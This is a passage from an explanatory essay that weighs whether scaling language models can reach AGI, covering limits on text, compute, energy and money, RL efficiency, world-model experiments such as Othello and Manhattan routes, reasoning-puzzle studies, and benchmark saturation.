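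Even if a lower loss brought every missing ability, shrinking the data term takes more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all of it. Many of the estimates in this debate come from Epoch AI, the research institute they work with.

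The date when the stock of text would run out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on more text, because it costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the standard amount of data, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times as much.

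That most extreme case has not happened, at least among developers who disclose their figures. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 11% of the estimated stock. That is about 20 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, but about 670 counting only those active for a given token. Hoffmann's rule comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so it isn't clear which count applies. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra was trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, so that model may be much closer to the limit.

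If text ran out with D at 300 trillion, the formula's data term would stay at 0.036 under the published constants, or 0.011 under the refit, even for an infinitely large model. In a simplified calculation, Villalobos and colleagues found that developers could keep enlarging their models on the same text and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the benefits levelled off. Running out of text would therefore slow the decline in loss well before stopping it.

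Repeating the text helps, but the estimate of 300 trillion already allows for that. A second reply is that models can write new text. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that this synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. It has since become a standard part of training, including Astra's. The gain from NVIDIA's generated exercises suggests that synthetic data can supplement human text, which is much easier than replacing it.

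Images and video could also help. Villalobos and colleagues count one image, or one second of video, as roughly 30 tokens, so matching the stock of text would take about 2.8 billion hours of video. But a model may not learn as much from video as from the same number of text tokens, since a film of a courtroom, for example, may include little information about the law.

They expected developers to find a way around the shortage, because companies would put more money into data as it became scarce relative to compute. That is a reasonable expectation given the incentives, but it depends on new methods. The shortage is therefore a strong objection to the claim that more of the same inputs will suffice. If scaling is expected to work together with new methods, the shortage mostly shows where those methods are needed.

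### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, and reaching it in five years would require compute to increase about 3.3-fold a year.

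Data centres have been growing at almost exactly that rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. The forecast therefore still looks attainable if building continues. For pretraining, however, text may well become scarce before chips do. The forecast run would need more human text than Villalobos and colleagues think exists, since their estimated stock is enough for about 5 × 10²⁸ operations if developers follow the 20-to-1 rule.

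The trend appeared to break in 2025, when GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor and some commentators declared scaling dead. Transformer reported two explanations that would make the break temporary: companies needed time to build larger data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend. OpenAI has since described Astra as its largest training run, which fits their expectation, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without a figure for pretraining compute.

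Chip supply is growing more slowly than demand from the leading laboratories. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. It could outpace the industry because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

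That reserve will not last long. If the two companies start with 20% of the world total and grow fourfold a year while that total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they get there in about three. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI does not expect progress to hit a "wall" at that point, because chips would keep improving and companies could still do research and train new models with a constant amount of compute.

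Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects take more years to plan and build, and expected Meta's Hyperion site to exceed 1.5 gigawatts only in late 2029 or 2030. By mid-2026, however, Epoch AI's data on individual sites put Hyperion on course to be the world's largest in January 2028. The general point about lead times still stands, but Hyperion has so far progressed faster than expected.

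Of the inputs to scaling, forecasters disagree most about electricity. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant generates about 7 gigawatts. Ostrovsky expects companies to get around this limit by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable, and thinks the power supply will probably keep up. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. Power can also be added quickly. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

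The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) is more cautious. It projects that data centres of all kinds will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that the AI-focused ones will triple their consumption, which is growth of about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together these figures would allow computing capacity to grow about 16-fold by 2030, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply it by nearly 100.

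So the trend in chips and the IEA's central projection probably can't both hold. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, twice the average rate the IEA expects from now on, so its projection requires a clear slowdown. The agency's reasons for expecting one are that grid connections are slow, orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need should last at least until the end of 2027. But even on the IEA's figures, compute would still grow substantially.

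### Whether the money will run out

Axios reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects that year, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in spending in the first quarter and projected over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or outside money to keep expanding.

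Outside money has been available so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this for the chips. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of those chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest guaranteed part. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

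Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that for the next few years. The evidence is weaker for the long run, because much of the lenders' confidence rests on Broadcom and Google, whose own fortunes depend partly on the AI boom. Revenue matters more than lenders' confidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that it spent on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue is therefore about the same size as its compute bill, before salaries and other costs.

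Sustaining the growth in compute becomes much harder after 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once the laboratories have absorbed the spare capacity, capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, even with cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. So the money for the last steps towards AGI would have to come from systems that already transform the economy without being AGI. That could happen, but it is an extra assumption that a simple extrapolation of the compute trend leaves out.

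### What reinforcement learning buys

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage of text, because the model produces its own attempts and needs only problems with checkable answers. But the philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it yields little improvement for the compute it uses.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, as compute increased about a hundredfold. The score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. Because the second line was half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times, as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, showed a rise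 from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, close to Ord's estimate.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites estimates that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more training compute. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

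Reinforcement learning nevertheless worked so well because it started with so little compute. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4, a tenfold increase makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

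*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a second article by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a reason for the poor return. In pretraining, each token can teach the model up to 16 bits at the start and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, a checker that only marks an attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. But one bit about whether a proof works may improve a model's mathematics more than thousands of bits about which synonym an author preferred.

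Ord's conclusion about costs is better supported than his figure of 1,000,000. Any input that starts at 1% of the total cost can grow for a while without raising the total much, but not indefinitely. The figure comes from multiplying several rough ratios, some of them taken from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and it assumes that methods stay the same. Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as the one for pretraining, and a more efficient algorithm could change how quickly performance improves with compute.

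The 2026 results only partly test Ord's argument. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came eleven months after his essay, so progress clearly did not stop. But Ord had allowed for another jump, and because OpenAI changed several things at once, the score can't be used to estimate how quickly performance improves with more reinforcement learning alone.

Ord's broader conclusion, that pretraining had stalled and inference was the remaining way to scale compute, has held up less well. OpenAI then made its largest training run to date and credited pretraining with part of the result. Better methods, which Ord's calculation leaves out, may also have contributed.

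### Paying for longer answers

The developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. At Astra's list price, a hundredfold increase in inference compute, like the one in Ord's example, raises the price of a five-cent answer to five dollars. That is very cheap for proving a theorem or fixing a difficult software fault, but far too expensive for answering a customer's question about a train ticket.

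Ord also objects that extra inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. This objection is serious if intelligence means learning efficiency, but it matters much less under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which is based only on performance.

Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of performance is also falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Even at the slowest of these rates, the five-dollar answer would cost about 56 cents a year later, and falling prices would offset a thirtyfold increase in the length of answers in about a year and a half. That weakens Ord's worry that reasoning models multiply the cost of every use.

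Demand has grown faster still. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. By November, it estimated that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold over the past year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so better chips and software were producing more tokens per operation. Supply was still growing much more slowly than tenfold a year. Until it catches up with demand, a laboratory that sells longer answers has fewer chips for training its next model.

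## Whether a text predictor can learn to model the world and reason

Suppose that text, chips and money never ran out. Some researchers would still expect language models to fall short of general intelligence, because they think that predicting text cannot teach what intelligence requires. Their argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence needs a world model, meaning an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions or other events will lead to. It also needs reasoning that still works on unfamiliar problems.
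2. Training a model to predict text produces neither.
3. More of the same training will not change that.

If all three are true, scaling text prediction alone will not reach AGI. The argument leaves out reinforcement learning, which the leading developers now add to text prediction. Critics who want the conclusion to cover today's models also have to show that this extra training doesn't supply what text prediction lacks.

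Whether the first premise holds depends on the definition of AGI. Anyone who defines AGI by efficient learning of new skills will probably accept it. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires only that a system outperform people at most paid work, so a system with an incomplete model of the world could meet it if the gaps rarely affected its work.

### LeCun, Marcus and Cao

Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just ..." as quoted in Transformer. He objects to training models to predict the exact next word. He wants a system that predicts a more abstract summary of what happens next and learns from the consequences of its own actions.

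Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has made a similar case since 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he repeats two of his early objections. One is that the measures that improve with scale, such as the error in predicting words, do not capture "genuine comprehension". The other is that scaling laws are only observed regularities and may stop holding. The second objection is a reason to doubt any long extrapolation, even if text prediction did teach a model about the world, so only the first supports the argument above. Marcus still held the first in December 2025, when he told an audience that language models lack world models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*.

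Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the net denser, but it always has small holes. He thinks a model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but cannot come up with truly new concepts.

Cao's image doesn't show how much the holes matter. Human knowledge has holes too, and a net works well enough if its holes are smaller than the fish. His claim about new concepts is also hard to test. His company says that its own system, which combines a language model with symbolic reasoning, proposed a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When a writer for Transformer and her editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar. Scientists had published papers on such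 structures for decades, so it isn't clear that either system invented anything.

Many researchers share these doubts. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky describes a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which most respondents believed that deep learning alone is not enough for AGI. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the association, told him that some models solve math olympiad problems but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. However, doubting that deep learning alone is enough is different from doubting that bigger models are enough. Brodsky's article switches between the two and doesn't give the wording of the survey question. The survey also predates GPT-5, and researchers' opinions are weak evidence on a question that experiments can address.

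### The Othello board

The best-known experiment on the second premise used Othello, a board game in which a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, and they represented each square only as one of 60 arbitrary symbols.

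The trained model's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check whether the trained model had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

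They then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% when used on an untrained model.

A probe can pick up information that a model stores but never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether the model used its internal board to choose moves. They changed the model's internal activity mid-calculation until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The model's predictions shifted to fit the altered position. Over 1,000 test cases, the predicted set of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game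 can reach, which the model could not have memorised.

Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had failed to read the board with a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the model's activity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a linear representation in the same model, so the board was easier to read than Li and colleagues had thought. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

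The second premise is therefore false as a general claim, because predicting a sequence can teach a model about the world that produced it. A critic can still make the narrower claim that this works for a board with 64 squares and a few exact rules but fails for anything as messy as a city.

### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented the streets of Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and generated millions of routes between them. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction.

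The models passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the city's layout. Almost 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their internal activity at least 91% of the time. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal moves are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

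They therefore designed two harder tests. In the first, they give the model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. In the second, the routes end in different situations, and the model should identify which continuations are possible after one but not the other. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests.

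| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Same place recognised | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To see what the models had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that a model's routes implied. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan.

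The faulty maps mattered when the models had to take detours. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a legal route 99% of the time. That fell to 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its own turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random routes coped far better, even though its implied map was also impossible. It succeeded 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced and 74% with three quarters replaced. A system can apparently improvise a good deal without a coherent map, which is a problem for the first premise as well as the second.

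Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the Othello models. The one trained on random games passed, but another, which Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, failed, making mistakes as soon as someone forced an unusual move on it. Experts avoid most legal positions, so their games reveal less about the rules.

The random data was more plentiful as well as more varied, but the middle row of the table suggests that quantity did not make the difference. The model in that row was trained on about ten times as many routes as the model trained on plain shortest routes, and it was 17 times as large, but its scores were about as poor. In this experiment, more varied data produced a better map, while more data of the same kind did not. That supports the third premise in a limited form. It does not support the claim that prediction itself is the obstacle, because the model trained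 on random routes also learned by prediction.

We can't assume these results hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra. The transformers in the street experiment were small, were trained only on directions and couldn't reason before answering. Vafa and colleagues also tested several general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were complete, but scored only 0.21 on recognising when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open. GPT-4 is now a very old model, though, so we can infer little from its score about later models trained to reason at length.

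### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that do reason at length on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased one step at a time without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping the positions of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

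Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at every puzzle size and used a program to check each move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to near zero. For reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the prompt included the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same size.

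The study drew a quick rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), much of it written by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen's most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs.

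Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of output tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the full solution for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13. This explains failures on the largest towers, which Shojaee and colleagues also removed. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would leave the answer unfinished, which is different from making an illegal move.

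Other retests also indicate that length limits were not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no cut-off answers in its Tower of Hanoi trials with a budget of 30,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled at around eight disks.

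The same retest overturned the River Crossing result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the case the Apple team had fallen back on. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty, and the failure at three pairs was a limitation of particular models in early 2025.

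In his last experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did this very well, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team answered that such programs are probably in the training data. That is a fair reply, and it also means that the puzzle, whose solution is famous, was never much of a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. It mostly measures whether a model can carry out a known procedure hundreds of times without a mistake.

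### How long answers go wrong

If a model's performance collapses suddenly as a puzzle grows, that looks like evidence that the model never understood the puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make this inference in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, because they expect reasoning to get worse gradually as problems grow and pattern matching to fail abruptly.

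A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as disks are added even if its skill at each move stays the same. If it gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing L moves is about pᴸ. With p at 99%, it solves five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks almost never. People would also make slips if they had to write out the 255 moves for eight disks without checking their work, and the Apple study had no human baseline.

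Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula does not fit real models well, because errors at different steps are related. In their account, the model is slightly inaccurate each time it picks out the relevant earlier parts of the text. These inaccuracies add up over the length of the task, and the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

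accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model looks almost perfect for a while and then fails quickly, although nothing about the way it works has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models. It fitted most of them closely, with some deviations and one complete failure. The formula would also explain why giving models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. If they already have the procedure but make mistakes while carrying it out, supplying it again won't prevent those mistakes. The good fit shows that an abrupt collapse is poor evidence that a model can't reason, though it doesn't prove that the models actually fail in this way.

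Newer models get further before they fail. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Apple's original models, usually broke down somewhere between the first and third levels on the harder kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro often reached the fifth or sixth and solved about 80% of all the puzzles it attempted. Its progress was uneven, however. It collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, where Gemini 3 Pro did not, and it solved only the easiest Sudoku. (Utsho and colleagues counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure, which may account for part of this.)

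Apple's finding that models give up on harder problems also looks less general now. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at rearranging stacks of blocks by listing which blocks have to come off first and dealing with them in order. Their reasoning gets longer in proportion to the length of the plan.

Accuracy still collapses when problems become deep enough. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested a frontier model called Sol on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol answered all ten problems correctly at a depth of 15 but only 1% at a depth of 255. When it could write and run code, it got 88% right at the greater depth. A system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved a task on the scale of the Tower of Hanoi with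 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model that did not correct its mistakes would need to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of doing this. The system succeeded because it used methods around its language models to keep errors out.

These results undermine most of the claim that language models cannot reason, but much of the claim that they are unreliable over long stretches when they work unaided still stands. Astra's near-perfect score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems than any Tower of Hanoi result, because nobody told Astra the rules. But OpenAI had also trained Astra with reinforcement learning, so a strict defender of the second premise can say that this training, not text prediction, made the difference. Anyone who says this gives up the larger claim that language models are a dead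 end.

### Alexander and Marcus on fixed failures

In 2022, Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander debated the third premise, that more of the same training will not help. Marcus had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander pointed out that later versions no longer made most of these mistakes, and predicted the same for the flaws of the image generator DALL-E.

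In a reply that Alexander quoted in a follow-up on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think that developers had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He thought that larger models matched patterns better because they had seen more examples of how people use words, but that anyone who tried could still break them easily. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

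Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find plenty of failures. The two men disagreed about whether those failures had a cause that scaling could not remove, which the bet would not have settled.

Alexander's main argument was that it is odd to treat steady improvement as evidence of a dead end. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters. GPT-3 had about a hundred billion, and it did noticeably better. The human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. If a system a thousand times smaller than the brain can reason somewhat, and an even smaller one can reason less, he saw no reason to rule out that a larger one would reason well.

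Alexander also doubted that a world model is a separate component that a mind either has or lacks. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody concludes from the child's mistakes that the child lacks a world model. Alexander thinks people start with simple pattern recognition and build up to something that resembles logic, and that a large enough network might do the same.

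One child and a short list of questions are weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out how the child improves. She handles objects and talks to people, and takes in only a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads. Her progress shows that a mind can develop a world model, but not that text is enough to develop one. Alexander himself was only close to 50% confident in his account of the brain, and argued mainly that Marcus had not ruled it out.

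The record of fixed failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because published questions can end up in training data and developers have good reason to fix mistakes that have embarrassed them. In a better test, the same critic would write new, unpublished questions of the same kind for each new model and record how many it fails. Marcus's theory predicts that failures will stay easy to find, while Alexander's predicts that they will become rare.

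In a later article, from 2025, Marcus writes that Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. These failures show that the extra compute did not eliminate such errors. To tell whether it made them less common, we would need to know how often each model failed on comparable questions, which Marcus doesn't report.

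Vafa and colleagues tested two sizes each of two models on seating puzzles. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the score for recognising equivalent sets of clues rose from 0.18 to 0.25, a difference small enough to be chance. The score for telling different situations apart rose from 0.23 to 0.57. Between the 72-billion and 110-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 1.5, the first score rose from 0.21 to 0.53 and the second barely changed. Larger models therefore did better on some measures of coherence but not on others. This is too little data to establish a trend, but scale does seem to have some effect on coherence.

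### What would count against each side

Marcus claims that the cause of a model's failures remains after the individual examples are fixed. Testing this requires a way to detect the cause other than by the failures themselves. Otherwise, he could keep his claim even if a model answered every question correctly. Probes and the tests that Vafa and colleagues designed provide such a way. If a model trained only on more text scored almost perfectly on them, in a domain as irregular as a real city, that would be strong evidence against his view. It would also be strong evidence if he and his colleagues could not get a model to fail on a long series of new, unpublished questions.

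Defenders of scale can also avoid being proved wrong, by answering every failure with the claim that the next model will fix it. Their view is testable only if they name a size or a date. Alexander, who defended scaling in this exchange, gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, so that it could, for example, beat a ten-year-old on Marcus's kind of question. He gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without a further change of paradigm, apart from additions such as sensors and longer context windows.

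The most direct test would be to repeat the Manhattan experiment with models of different sizes, keeping the training routes and method the same. If the maps became steadily more coherent as model size increased, the third premise would be false in at least that case. If the maps stayed impossible while the models got better at predicting turns, the critics would have a clear example of what they describe, in which loss falls but the model's grasp of the world doesn't improve.

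## Why benchmarks saturate and how they are replaced

Few benchmarks stay informative over several generations of models, but researchers need such benchmarks to find out whether language models have stopped improving. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%. In the same table, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, where a model carries out research tasks by typing commands into a computer. Someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would think that progress had nearly stopped.

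### Telling the top models apart

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart and are also near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. In the paper's data, LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, had stagnated, with the top five models scoring around 79% and within 1.1 percentage points of each other. A better model has much more room to pull ahead on a stagnated test than on a saturated one.

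Their saturation index measures how crowded the top of the table is:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, which is roughly how much that gap would vary by chance with a different set of similar questions. It is

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

where m is the effective size of the test. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, n. An index near 1 means that the gap is tiny compared with the noise. They call values from 0.7 "high" and values from 0.9 "very high".

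In OpenAI's table, the best score on GPQA Diamond is 96.0% and the fifth best is 93.7%, a gap of 0.023. The effective size is √198, or about 14, which gives a standard error of 0.083. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives an R of 0.28. S is then about 0.93, which is very high.

The usual formula for a standard error would use all 198 questions, giving a standard error of 0.022, an R of 1.04 and an index of only 0.34, which counts as moderate. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the question count because the tests they studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full count the biggest tests would almost never look saturated. When they tried the full count, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index therefore ranks tests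 by saturation reasonably well but is a poor measure of how saturated each one is.

A gap between two scores usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On GPQA Diamond, the gap between first and fifth place is four or five questions, which is about equal to its standard error even with the full count. Because all the models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences, but it requires more than the totals in a launch table. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

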